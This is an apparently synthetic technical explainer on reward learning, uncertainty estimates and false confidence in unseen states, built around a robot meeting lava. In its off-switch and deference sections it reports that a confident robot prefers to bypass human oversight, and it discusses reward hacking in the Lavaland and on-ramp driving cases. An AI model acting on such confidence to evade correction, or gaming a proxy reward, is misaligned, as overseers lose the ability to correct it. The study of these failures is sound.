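# Confident reward estimates in unseen states: why they arise and which uncertainty representations prevent them

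## How a learner can be sure of its parameters and ignorant of a new state

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their behavior and feedback, because programmers can seldom specify the objective correctly in advance. It produces a reward model, a function that scores states, actions or responses by how much people want them. Robots use reward models to choose routes and movements. Chatbot developers use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly.

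Some reward models estimate their own uncertainty, and engineers would like to use these estimates to have a system act carefully or ask a person when the model's uncertainty is high. But data can determine a reward model's parameters almost exactly and still carry no information about an unseen state, meaning a state of a kind that the training data do not contain. Whether the uncertainty estimate rises in such a state depends on how the learner represents rewards, and with some ordinary representations it wrongly stays near zero.

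### From human choices to a posterior

The human data may be demonstrations of a task, choices of the better of two robot trajectories or chatbot responses, or a reward function that a programmer wrote by hand. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner looks for a reward under which a demonstration was sensible. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even a hand-written reward function only as evidence of what the programmer meant, since the programmer may have forgotten something.

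*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one formula covers demonstrations, comparisons and written rewards. It treats each piece of data as a choice from a set of options. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person could have shown, and for a comparison, they are the two on display. For a written reward, they are all the reward functions the programmer could have written, each standing for the behavior it would produce. The probability that a person picks option c is proportional to exp(β·r(c)), where r(c) is the reward of the behavior behind c and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. The choice is random at β = 0, and the probability of a mistake approaches zero as β grows.

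With that formula, the learner can apply Bayes' rule. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the reward functions it can consider (its hypothesis space). It multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed choices under each reward function, then rescales to get the posterior. As data accumulate, the posterior usually narrows around one parameter setting, which is called concentration. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers such a posterior from expert demonstrations and uses it to maximize expected return, guard against bad outcomes, or pick the starting state for the next demonstration.

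Data can narrow a learner's beliefs about some reward weights but not others. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a small grid world whose reward has three weights: one for going on a rug, one for getting it dirty and one for reaching a goal. A comparison between two paths rules out every weight vector that makes going on the rug good. Both paths end at the goal, so neither this comparison nor thousands more like it would give any information about the goal weight.

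How sharp the posterior is matters a great deal in assistance games, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines as games where a human and a robot act together toward the human's objective, which the human knows and the robot at first does not. An unsure robot has reason to ask and to accept correction, because the human's response carries information about the reward. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human veto it. When the robot's belief about the plan's value is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the advantage of announcing goes to 0 as the standard deviation goes to 0. If the human makes mistakes, a robot that is certain of the plan's value does worse by announcing it, so it prefers to bypass the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling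 game* (2025) likewise proves that, with a human who makes mistakes, the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain.

So the robot defers less as it learns. In simulations in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a robot that learned from a human's orders eventually followed an order only when it was the best action. That is fine if the posterior has concentrated on the truth. The essay *Fully updated deference* argues more generally that once an AI has learned all it can about its goal, it has no reason to defer, even if its prior led it to the wrong goal. False confidence about unseen states is a narrower problem and arises earlier, because the robot loses its incentive to ask about a state before anyone has taught it anything about that state.

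### Certainty about weights, certainty about states

The simplest reward model is linear. A feature is a measured property of a state, such as its color or whether it contains grass. Write φ(s) for the list of features of state s and w for a list of weights, one per feature. The reward is the weighted sum

r(s) = w·φ(s).

Suppose people give numerical ratings of states, each equal to the true reward plus random noise with variance σ², and suppose the prior on w is Gaussian. The chapter *Regression* in Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes derives what follows. The posterior on w is again Gaussian, with a covariance matrix Σ that is the inverse of

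A = ΦΦᵀ/σ² + (prior covariance)⁻¹,

where the columns of Φ are the feature lists of the rated states. The posterior also implies a spread in the reward of any single state. This is the predictive variance:

Var[r(s)] = φ(s)ᵀ Σ φ(s).

Σ describes uncertainty about the weights, while φ(s)ᵀΣφ(s) describes uncertainty about the reward in one state, and neither can substitute for the other. Bortolussi's *Statistical Machine Learning Gaussian Processes* describes the fitted line in such a regression as a random line whose height at each point is a random variable. A learner might know 99 of its 100 weights almost perfectly and still be very uncertain about a state whose reward depends on the hundredth. Conversely, a state that looks unlike anything in the training data gets a confident reward estimate if its features are a mixture of familiar ones.

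With independent priors of variance 1, as ratings accumulate on a fixed set of states, the predictive variance of a new state tends to the squared length of the part of φ(s) that no weighted combination of the training feature lists can reproduce. If there is no such part, the variance goes to zero, however novel the state is in the ordinary sense. *Regression* also points out that predictive uncertainty in a linear model grows with the magnitude of the input. A state whose features are all zero has a predicted reward of exactly 0 with a variance of exactly 0, even before the learner has seen any data.

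The formula is still used on large models. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for language-model reward models, includes one that computes √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Here z is an embedding, the list of numbers a language model produces from a prompt and a response, and H serves the same purpose as A.

### Grass, dirt and lava

The standard illustration comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' work on written rewards. An engineer designs a robot to cross terrain, expecting it to meet grass and dirt, but in deployment it meets lava. The calculation below simplifies the example by having people rate terrain directly. It uses the true rewards from one of their experiments, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The prior on each weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is also 1. People rate grass and dirt n times each, their ratings average out to the true rewards,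 and nobody rates lava.

Start with one indicator feature per terrain, so that grass = (1,0,0), dirt = (0,1,0) and lava = (0,0,1). The matrix A is diagonal, and so is its inverse:

```
A = diag(1 + n, 1 + n, 1)
Σ = diag(1/(1 + n), 1/(1 + n), 1)
```

The data contain no lava, so the standard deviation of the lava weight stays at its initial value of 1, even after a billion ratings of grass and dirt.

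Now describe the same terrain by color, with one feature for red and one for green: grass = (0,1), dirt = (0.5,0.5), lava = (1,0). Each grass rating adds 1 to the green-green entry of A. Each dirt rating adds 0.25 to all four entries. Together with the prior that gives

```
A = | 1 + 0.25n      0.25n    |
    |   0.25n      1 + 1.25n  |

det A = (1 + 0.25n)(1 + 1.25n) − (0.25n)²
      = 1 + 1.5n + 0.25n²

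Σ = (1/det A) × | 1 + 1.25n    −0.25n    |
                |  −0.25n     1 + 0.25n  |
```

Lava is (1,0), so its predictive variance is the top left entry of Σ, which is (1 + 1.25n)/(1 + 1.5n + 0.25n²). At n = 100 the variance is 126/2651, or 0.048, and the standard deviation is 0.22. At n = 10,000 the standard deviation is 0.022.

| Features | n | Dirt: mean and standard deviation | Lava: mean and standard deviation |
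|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 100 | +0.10, 0.10 | 0, 1 |
| Indicators | 10,000 | +0.10, 0.010 | 0, 1 |
| Colors | 100 | +0.09, 0.10 | +0.38, 0.22 |
| Colors | 10,000 | +0.10, 0.010 | +0.40, 0.022 |

The color learner predicts that lava's reward is about four times dirt's, with almost no uncertainty. In color space, lava equals twice dirt minus grass, so the learner estimates its reward as 2(0.1) − (−0.2) = 0.4. The average rating of each terrain has variance 1/n, so the lava estimate has variance of about 4/n + 1/n = 5/n. Dirt and grass differ in hue, so their colors span the whole plane, and the learner becomes confident about the reward of every color.

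The calculation is correct given its premises, but the premise that reward is linear in color is false. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly note that if they had encoded terrain as RGB values in their own experiments, the hypothesis space would probably have contained no good approximation to the true reward. This is misspecification, which means that the truth lies outside the learner's hypothesis space. More data of the same kind make the problem worse because they shrink the error bar around a wrong number, while an engineer watching the posterior covariance would see only what looks like healthy convergence.

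Small additions to the features give limited help. A constant term changes almost nothing, because lava's feature list is still twice dirt's minus grass's when every list gains a 1. A third feature for blue helps only to the extent that lava is blue. If lava is (1, 0, 0.1) and the other two contain no blue, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.10, so the predicted +0.40 is still four standard deviations above zero.

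The problem is even starker when people never rate anything and only say whether they prefer dirt or grass. Under a linear color reward, comparisons depend on differences between feature lists. Dirt minus grass and lava minus dirt are both (0.5, −0.5), so every vote for dirt over grass counts in full as a vote for lava over dirt.

A more flexible learner may or may not avoid false confidence about a new state. A Gaussian process, for example, places the probability distribution directly on the reward function, and whether it avoids the problem depends on its kernel, the function that sets how strongly the rewards of two states are correlated.

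### Ignorance and noise

The noise variance of 1 in this example doesn't shrink with more data. Even after 10,000 people have rated grass, the next rating will typically differ from the average by about 1. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, and it comes from noise or disagreement in human judgments. The predictive variance computed above is epistemic uncertainty. It comes from lack of knowledge, so the right data would reduce it, and only this kind of uncertainty can show that lava is new to the learner.

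The two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse because a single number can reflect either. If a reward model gives a 50% chance that people prefer response A to response B, its estimates of the two rewards may be precise and equal, or it may have no information about either. *RewardUQ* lists some methods that train a model to predict the variance of human ratings, which captures the aleatoric part. Others infer uncertainty from the gap between two predicted rewards, without modeling uncertainty about the rewards themselves. There is no particular reason to expect either measure to rise in an unseen state such as lava.

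### Three causes of false confidence

Sometimes the learner has no representation of the novel property. In the indicator example, deleting the lava feature leaves two indicators. If lava sets off neither, its features are (0,0), and the model predicts a reward of exactly 0 with no uncertainty. If the sensors register lava as dirt, the model predicts +0.1 with the same error bar as for dirt. *Gaussian processes*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture notes, warns more generally that Bayesian linear regression is often too certain when the model is too simple or has too few basis functions (features).

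Milli and colleagues measured how omitting features affects a robot that takes orders. Their simulated human cared about ten features. Robots that lacked some of them obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features erred toward obedience but eventually reached the best possible performance. This is a fair argument for including extra features, at least when they cover what turns out to matter.

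In the color example, the learner does represent lava's redness, but it has already learned the weight for red from dirt, which is also partly red. This fault is harder to notice than a missing feature.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* why tracking uncertainty over the weights does not expose either fault. The posterior compares the hypotheses with one another but does not test whether any of them is correct. In one of their cases, a person keeps pushing a robot arm so that it carries cups closer to the table, but distance to the table is not among the robot's features. To detect such gaps, they have the robot infer β, the reliability of the human, along with the weights. If the person looks erratic under every weight setting, the estimate of β is low, and the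 robot can conclude that its model lacks something.

The check works only when some human input fits the model badly, and in the color example all of it fits well. Two weights reproduce the two average ratings almost perfectly, so the ratings look like those of a consistent person with linear tastes. The misfit would show only once somebody rated lava. Similarly, Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain an input fairly well with the wrong features and attribute the rest to slight noise, and that this becomes more likely as the hypothesis space grows richer.

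The remaining cause is approximate inference. Posteriors can't be computed exactly for most models larger than the toy above, and approximations can shrink the variance. The common Laplace approximation finds the best parameter setting and fits a Gaussian to the curvature around it. For a whole language model the curvature matrix is usually too large to handle, so, as *RewardUQ* describes, researchers apply the method to a subset of the parameters. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to a reward head of about 512 parameters on top of a frozen language model. This treats every parameter outside the head as known. The equivalent in the terrain example would be to compute a posterior for the grass and dirt weights but fix the lava weight at its starting value of 0. The standard deviation for lava would then be 0 instead of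 the correct value of 1.

Sampling can lose variance too. Many methods represent the posterior by a few sampled weight vectors and plan against the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got more robust behavior when they took the worst sample separately at each time step than when they took one worst sample for the whole trajectory. They explain that the whole-trajectory version needs a single sample that gives every terrain type a low weight. With ten unseen terrains and independent, symmetric priors, only about one sample in a thousand gives all ten a negative weight.

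These causes need different remedies. Computing the posterior more accurately restores the variance that an approximation lost, but it won't help the color learner, whose exact posterior is already confident. Only a different set of features or candidate rewards will help that learner.

### What a decision does with the uncertainty

Even an accurate variance does not change the behavior of a system that maximizes expected reward. When reward is linear in the features, the expected reward of a state is E[w]·φ(s), which does not depend on the spread of w. Milli and colleagues use this to prove that the optimal robot in their setting acts on the posterior mean. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) credits Ramachandran and Amir (2007) with an early form of the result, that acting on the mean reward minimizes the expected loss. Whether or not the reward model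 is linear, an agent that cannot learn more about the reward behaves the same if it replaces its distribution over reward functions with their mean, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in the off-switch paper.

The indicator learner keeps its full uncertainty about lava, but this does little to protect an agent that maximizes expected reward. The mean for lava is still 0, the prior mean, and the mean for grass is −0.2, so the agent chooses a path over lava instead of an equally long path over grass.

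Uncertainty can alter such a choice in two ways. One is pessimism, which means choosing by a lowered estimate, such as the mean minus two standard deviations. For the indicator learner, lava then scores −2, far below dirt and grass, so the robot avoids it. For the color learner at n = 100, lava scores −0.06 and dirt −0.10, so the robot still prefers lava to dirt. At n = 10,000, lava scores +0.36 and dirt +0.08.

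The other way is to let the agent ask. In the off-switch game, the agent can announce a plan, here crossing the lava, to a human who always vetoes a bad one, and stopping has a value of 0. By the formula of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the indicator learner expects to gain 0.40 by announcing the plan first, four times the reward for a step on dirt. The color learner expects to gain only 0.004 at n = 100. At n = 10,000, its estimate for lava is about 18 standard deviations above zero, and the gain is too small to justify interrupting anyone. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its variance matched that of the true posterior, and an underconfident robot was ineffective, so adding doubt to every judgment would not be a good substitute for representing uncertainty accurately.

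## Uncertainty over the weights of known features

The indicator learner in the lava example stayed uncertain because it had a separate weight for lava and nobody had rated any lava. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed a general method for this situation, called inverse reward design. They argue that a written reward function is evidence of what its designer wants only in the environments the designer had in mind. An engineer who tests a robot only on grass and dirt and leaves the lava weight at zero has not expressed an opinion about lava, because the tests would have come out the same with a lava weight of −100.

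The method keeps the linear reward r(s) = w·φ(s) and treats only the weights as uncertain. Bayesian inference finds the weight vectors that could have led the designer to write the given reward function. A pessimistic planner then steers the robot away from states whose reward is low under some of those vectors.

### From a written reward to a posterior

Call the written reward the proxy, with weights v, and let w be the weights that capture what the designer really wants. To connect the two, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment if it optimized v. Write φ(v) for the feature counts of that behavior, meaning the total of each feature along the path, averaged over the paths the robot might take. A path over six dirt cells and one grass cell has a dirt count of 6 and a grass count of 1. The true reward of the behavior is then w·φ(v), and the model of the designer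 is

P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ(v)).

This is the general formula for human choices again, with written rewards as the options and β as the designer's reliability. Bayes' rule then gives

```
P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ(u)) du
```

where the integral runs over every proxy u that the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops the learner from favoring weights that simply make everything look good. A weight vector gains probability only if the designer's proxy does better under it than the alternatives do.

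Z(w) is intractable unless the set of possible proxies is small, because each value of the integrand requires solving a planning problem to find φ(u). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a finite sample of proxies, plans once for each and replaces the integral with a sum. Adding the candidate w itself to the sample helped, presumably because the sum then always includes a behavior that suits w.

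The other approximation integrates over trajectories ξ instead of proxies:

Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

The expression inside the brackets is the normalizer from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for learning from demonstrations, so β can be interpreted as a number of demonstrations. The robot plans in the training environment with the proxy, then learns from the resulting behavior as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. β is larger when the robot trusts the designer more.

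With either approximation, two proxies that lead to the same training behavior lead to the same posterior, even if one penalizes lava and the other rewards it.

### Why the lava weight stays uncertain

If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry of φ(u) is zero for every proxy u. The lava weight therefore drops out of the formula, and its posterior equals its prior, provided the weights are independent under the prior. The same holds for any combination of weights that doesn't affect training behavior. If two sensors always agree in training, behavior depends only on the sum of their weights, so the learner cannot infer which sensor the designer cares about.

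A small calculation shows how little the method infers. Suppose the training environment offers one route over dirt and one over grass, each counting as one unit of terrain. Each weight is either +1 or −1, with equal prior probability. The designer can write one of two proxies, one for each route, and picks the one that sends the robot over dirt. With β = 2, the posterior is:

| Weights of dirt and grass | Before | After |
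|---|---|---|
| Dirt +1, grass −1 | 25% | 49% |
| Both +1 | 25% | 25% |
| Both −1 | 25% | 25% |
| Dirt −1, grass +1 | 25% | 1% |

In every row, lava is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. It is also still unclear whether dirt is good or merely no worse than grass. A more reliable designer would not help much here, because the two middle rows stay at 25% each however large β becomes.

The mean weights are +0.48 for dirt, 0 for lava and −0.48 for grass, so a robot that maximizes expected reward would still cross lava rather than grass.

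### Worst-case planning needs a reference point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan against the worst of several weight vectors w_i sampled from the posterior, in either of the two ways mentioned earlier:

```
whole trajectory:   maximize  min over i of  w_i·φ(ξ)
per time step:      maximize  sum over t of  (min over i of  w_i·φ(s_t))
```

The per-step version did better in the trials and is also easier to plan with, because each state gets one fixed reward and any ordinary planner can be used. With the whole-trajectory minimum, the reward may no longer be a sum of separate rewards for each state, and planning requires a special linear program.

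However, the per-step minimum ignores how the rewards of different states are linked. Suppose one cell is worth x and the next is worth −x, where x might be anything from −1 to 1. Crossing both cells is worth exactly 0 whatever x is, but the per-step minimum scores the crossing at −2. Its advantage in the trials probably came from the small number of samples, and with enough samples the whole-trajectory version would reflect the posterior more accurately.

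Both versions have a further problem. Take the dirt and grass posterior above and put the robot in front of three routes, one each over dirt, grass and lava. The worst plausible weight of each terrain is −1, so the three routes tie, although the robot has good evidence that dirt is at least as good as grass. The training data determine only differences between rewards, and the worst case of each route taken alone depends on an absolute level that nobody has specified. The robot must therefore measure each route against something, and the choice decides what it does:

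| Reward measured relative to | Dirt | Grass | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dirt | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Lava | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The robot takes the dirt route when dirt is the reference point, but drives into the lava when lava is, because lava then scores 0 under every sampled weight vector. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a choice between two actions. If the designer happens to code the features so that one action has all zeros, a worst-case planner picks that action unless the other scores higher under every sampled weight vector.

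They tried three reference points. Fixing the value of the initial state at zero makes the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Using the average feature counts from training makes it fall back on behavior similar to what it would have done in training. The third option subtracts the log of the normalizer of the maximum-entropy trajectory distribution, which roughly controls for the total reward available. The training feature counts worked best, which they attribute to the test maps resembling the training maps, so that a familiar kind of path was usually available. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

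A more recent proposal lets the reference point vary with the reward function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider all reward functions consistent with the feedback and choose whatever minimizes the worst-case loss over them. For planning, the loss is regret, which is the reward of the best possible policy minus the reward of the chosen one. This removes the arbitrary zero, but it does not necessarily keep the robot out of the lava. In the three-route example, the dirt and lava routes both have a worst-case regret of 2. For the dirt route, this occurs if dirt is −1 and lava is +1. A robot that can randomize minimizes its worst-case regret by flipping a coin between dirt and lava.

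The coin flip is reasonable if missing a reward is as bad as suffering an equal loss. Most people would not want a robot to reason this way about lava, which suggests that the caution in inverse reward design comes largely from treating familiar behavior as the default. A prior under which unfamiliar terrain can do more harm than good would have a similar effect. Lazzati and Metelli would also report the size of the unavoidable worst-case loss, which they call the uninformativeness of the feedback, and treat a large value as a reason to collect more feedback. The algorithm they develop in detail only estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another.

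### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava when it planned with the inferred posterior and when it took the proxy literally.

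There were four conditions:

- **Side effects.** The robot had an indicator feature for each terrain, including lava.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot had two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target. They always agreed in training, but on the test map lava looked like grass to one and like a target to the other.
- **Raw observations.** No feature stood for lava. Each cell produced 50 numbers from a Gaussian distribution that depended on its terrain. The designer fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells.
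- **Classifier outputs.** The cells produced the same 50 numbers, but the designer trained a classifier to recognize dirt, grass and target, and wrote a reward on its output.

With indicator features, inverse reward design reliably kept the robot out of the lava, while a robot that took the proxy reward literally often went in. Inverse reward design also worked in the reward-hacking condition because the training data determined only the combined weight of the two sensors. A reward that relied entirely on either sensor was as likely as the proxy, so the robot headed for cells that both sensors identified as targets.

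The results with raw observations were close to those with indicators. The average observations of three training terrains span at most three of the 50 dimensions, so lava almost certainly differs from them in directions that had little effect on training behavior. It also matters that the robot learned from behavior and not from the designer's fitted weights. The observations of each terrain vary around their average. If they vary in all 50 directions, an ordinary Bayesian regression on enough of the same examples would narrow the uncertainty about every weight and give a confident reward estimate for lava.

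All methods did much worse with classifier outputs. The classifier had no category for lava, so when a map had several lava cells, there was a fair chance that it would label at least one of them a target, which the literal robot would then seek out. For inverse reward design, inference was difficult because the training behavior came from a planner that used only classified terrain, and a classification is a nonlinear function of the observations. The method had to find a linear reward that reproduced this behavior and also determine which weights remained uncertain. Finding such a reward was much easier with raw observations because the proxy was already linear.

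The experiment's measure of success, the fraction of runs that touch lava, is generous because a robot that never moved would score perfectly. It also doesn't show how much useful reward the cautious robot gave up. The designer was simulated too, and in the two indicator conditions the proxy was drawn at random.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) reports a similar pattern in robot navigation with real terrain categories. One of its three models implicitly gave mud a weight of zero and so ranked mud above grass. The two risk-averse Bayesian models ranked mud below grass and asphalt because their estimates of its weight were highly uncertain.

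### What the method assumes

The robot avoids anything unfamiliar, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede would include a giant pot of gold. In the three-route example, the robot would give the lava cell the same score if it contained gold, because it has no information about whether the cell is good or bad. Pessimism in general has this drawback, and more accurate inference would not remove it.

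Inverse reward design also needs features that can represent the true reward, which RGB values probably could not do. With the red and green coding from the lava example, a preference for dirt over grass implies a preference for lava, so the worst-case planner would not treat lava as risky. The method only preserves the uncertainty about new states that the features allow, which was a great deal with 50 dimensions and three training terrains but would be very little with two colors.

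Inverse reward design also assumes that the proxy works well in training. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that this assumption fails on the benchmarks they study, where optimizing the written reward leads to very poor behavior in the original environment. For example, a driving reward based on average velocity can lead vehicles to block highway on-ramps. Inverse reward design would treat this behavior as β demonstrations of good driving.

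Their alternative trains a policy on the proxy, shows people its trajectories next to those of a reference policy, and learns a correction to add to the proxy. It needed substantially fewer human preferences than learning a reward from scratch. But the corrected reward is a single function with no estimate of its uncertainty. In a state that none of the compared trajectories reached, the robot gets the proxy's original value plus whatever the correction network outputs. So the method repairs errors that people have had a chance to see, but an engineer would still need another way to flag unseen hazards such as the lava.

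Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object to the assumption that there is a true reward the robot could recover. In their example, one switch leads to a safe end state and another to an unsafe one, and a human supervisor has the switches mixed up. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor makes the robot press the wrong switch, so no reward satisfies the supervisor's expectations in both the imagined environment and the real one. They conclude that the robot should infer which states the person expects it to reach or avoid.

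The example seems to depend on attaching the reward to the button presses, because the robot can no longer act once it reaches an end state. A reward for being in the safe state would work in both environments. A robot using inverse reward design could infer such a reward and press the correct button if it treated the environment the supervisor mistakenly imagines as its training environment. It would need to know what the supervisor believes, but Mechergui and Sreedharan assume this knowledge for their own algorithm too.

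They also compared the two methods in five grid-world domains. A version of inverse reward design violated about 1 to 6 expectations on average, depending on the domain and grid size. Their own method is guaranteed never to choose a policy that violates any, and it asked the user about 1 to 14 questions. The result is weak evidence against inverse reward design, because the version they tested did not use the posterior. It assigned a fixed positive reward to possible goal states and a fixed negative one to possibly forbidden states, and it could not ask the user questions.

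### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected agents to get past blanket avoidance by asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea with an example about booking flights. A user writes a reward that penalizes price and layovers, and in training the agent correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight. The user forgets to penalize red-eye flights because the agent never wrongly picked one. Inverse reward design can infer only that the $7 flight was the best available, which leaves the red-eye weight uncertain.

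In the active version, the user chooses between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would select a $6 red-eye flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but the user's choice of the daytime flight shows that the red-eye penalty is larger than the $2 price difference. A perfectly reliable designer who picks one proxy from a set of N can give at most N different answers, while repeated pairwise comparisons can reveal a complete ranking of all N.

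The agent chooses questions that maximize the expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about the user's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true reward. The subtraction stops it from asking questions whose answers are unpredictable only because people answer noisily. The agent can also fix most of the weights and ask the user to set the remaining few.

In simulations with 20 features and a million candidate reward functions, active questions led to much lower regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. The agent could learn a quadratic reward by asking only about linear ones. But when it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became falsely confident, as the color learner did. Its posterior became narrow while its regret in new environments stayed high.

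Asking in this way resolves the red-eye problem but not the lava problem. Red-eye flights were available in training, so the agent could ask a question whose answer depended on their weight. If the training environment has no lava, reward functions that differ only in their lava weight produce identical behavior there, so asking the user to compare them yields no information. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot infer the weight of an absent feature and suggest designing new environments that contain it. Their agent also plans with the posterior mean, so it has no protection against lava in the meantime.

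*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses both gaps. The robot stores the environments it encounters in deployment until it has a batch, then selects questions that are informative across the whole batch. The human answers each question separately for every environment. Until the answers arrive, a risk-averse planner limits the danger by using either the worst reward from 10 or 100 samples or the mean reward minus a multiple of the variance.

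In one experiment, each new batch introduced features that had been zero in all earlier ones. The robot needed about 40 human answers to reach optimal performance, compared with 30 or fewer when all the features were present from the start. While the robot was still very uncertain, the risk-averse planner's paths had roughly half the reward variance of those from a planner that maximized expected reward. A penalty of one times the variance worked better than the heavier penalty or either worst-case rule.

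These numbers come from a 12 × 12 grid world with simulated humans, who answer using a known true reward. The weight vector had places for the "new" features from the beginning. A robot without a lava feature would have no lava weight to be uncertain about, and so no reason to ask about lava. Liampas also found that the cautious robots tended to stay close to their starting point, a problem he calls "blindness to success". He adds that a very large variance penalty could make a robot prefer a harmful action with a certain outcome to a helpful one with an uncertain outcome.

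### Combining rewards from several environments

Designers can also cover more ground before deployment. Normally they tune one reward function until it works in every training environment, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment. Each reward is evidence about the same true weights, so the robot multiplies the likelihoods:

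P(w | v₁, …, v_N) ∝ P(w) · P(v₁ | w, environment 1) · … · P(v_N | w, environment N).

An environment with dirt and grass gives information about the weights of those two features, and another with dirt and lava gives information about lava's weight relative to dirt's. The designer never has to consider all the trade-offs at once.

Unlike most research in this area, this work tested the approach on real people. Thirty participants designed rewards for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average than writing one joint reward and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. In the grid-world study, treating the joint reward as evidence instead of following it literally also lowered regret, though separate rewards still did better. The participants saw the desired trajectory on screen, so they had to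 express a goal but not decide on one.

The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five in every environment, the designer faced the same trade-offs as in joint design, and with only two, the task was easy with either method. In unseen states, the benefit extends only to terrain that appears in at least one training environment. The weight of a terrain that appears in none keeps its prior, and Ratner and colleagues plan with the posterior mean, so their robot would ignore that uncertainty without a risk-averse planner.

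### Worst cases without a posterior

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) keeps the pessimism but drops the Bayesian model of the designer. It assumes only that the true reward has a given correlation with the proxy on the states and actions visited by a reference policy (an existing way of behaving). The new policy maximizes its reward under the worst reward function that fits this assumption.

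The assumption doesn't constrain the reward in states the reference policy never visits, so the worst case there can be arbitrarily bad. Unlike inverse reward design, this version doesn't depend on having a feature for lava. The robot would avoid even a lava cell that looked like a mixture of familiar colors, provided it could tell that the reference policy had never entered that cell, but it would also avoid the pot of gold for the same reason.

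To make the method less conservative, Liu and colleagues also developed a version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Its derivation requires the reference data to contain some information about every combination of features, so the features can't include an indicator for a terrain the reference policy never encountered. In inverse reward design, that kind of indicator keeps the reward for lava uncertain. Without it, the states the policy has seen limit the range of possible rewards for an unseen state.

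Their experiments show how this hurts performance when the features are wrong. In a pandemic-policy simulation, for example, the proxy left out a political cost that had a large weight in the true reward. The linear version performed best on worst-case rewards built from the features it was given. When the worst-case rewards were built from the true features instead, the linear version got worse, while the general version did almost as well as before.

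A practical weakness of the general version is that it relies on a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state than the reference policy does. In theory, the estimate becomes enormous in states the reference policy never visits, which drives the new policy away from them. When Liu and colleagues examined an earlier method that uses the same kind of estimate, they found that its network had received too little training and that its policies still entered such states. More training greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and blood glucose simulations, the network flagged no such states for any policy, but Liu and colleagues could not rule out that it had missed some.

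## Uncertainty over whole reward functions with Gaussian processes

The learners described so far represent uncertainty only about the weights of known features, which is why the color learner's reward estimate for lava was falsely confident. A Gaussian process represents uncertainty about the reward function itself. The reward can then be almost any smooth function of the state, and the uncertainty about a new state's reward depends on how similar that state is to the ones people have already judged.

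The engineer defines similarity by choosing the kernel, and a poor choice reproduces the color learner's false confidence. The algorithm that pioneered Gaussian processes in inverse reinforcement learning also discards their variance.

### The kernel and the posterior

Under a Gaussian process prior, the rewards of any finite set of states have a joint Gaussian distribution. Researchers usually set its mean to zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the rewards of states x and x′, so k(x, x) is the prior variance of the reward in state x.

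Suppose people have rated some states exactly, with ratings y. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between the rated states, and let k be the list of kernel values between those states and a new state x. Conditioning the joint Gaussian on the ratings gives

```
mean      =  kᵀ K⁻¹ y
variance  =  k(x, x) − kᵀ K⁻¹ k
```

With noisy ratings, K + σ²I replaces K. The posterior variance at x is the prior variance minus a term for what the ratings reveal about the reward at x. *Regression* points out that this variance depends on which states people rated, not on the ratings themselves. Surprising ratings therefore can't make a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel more uncertain.

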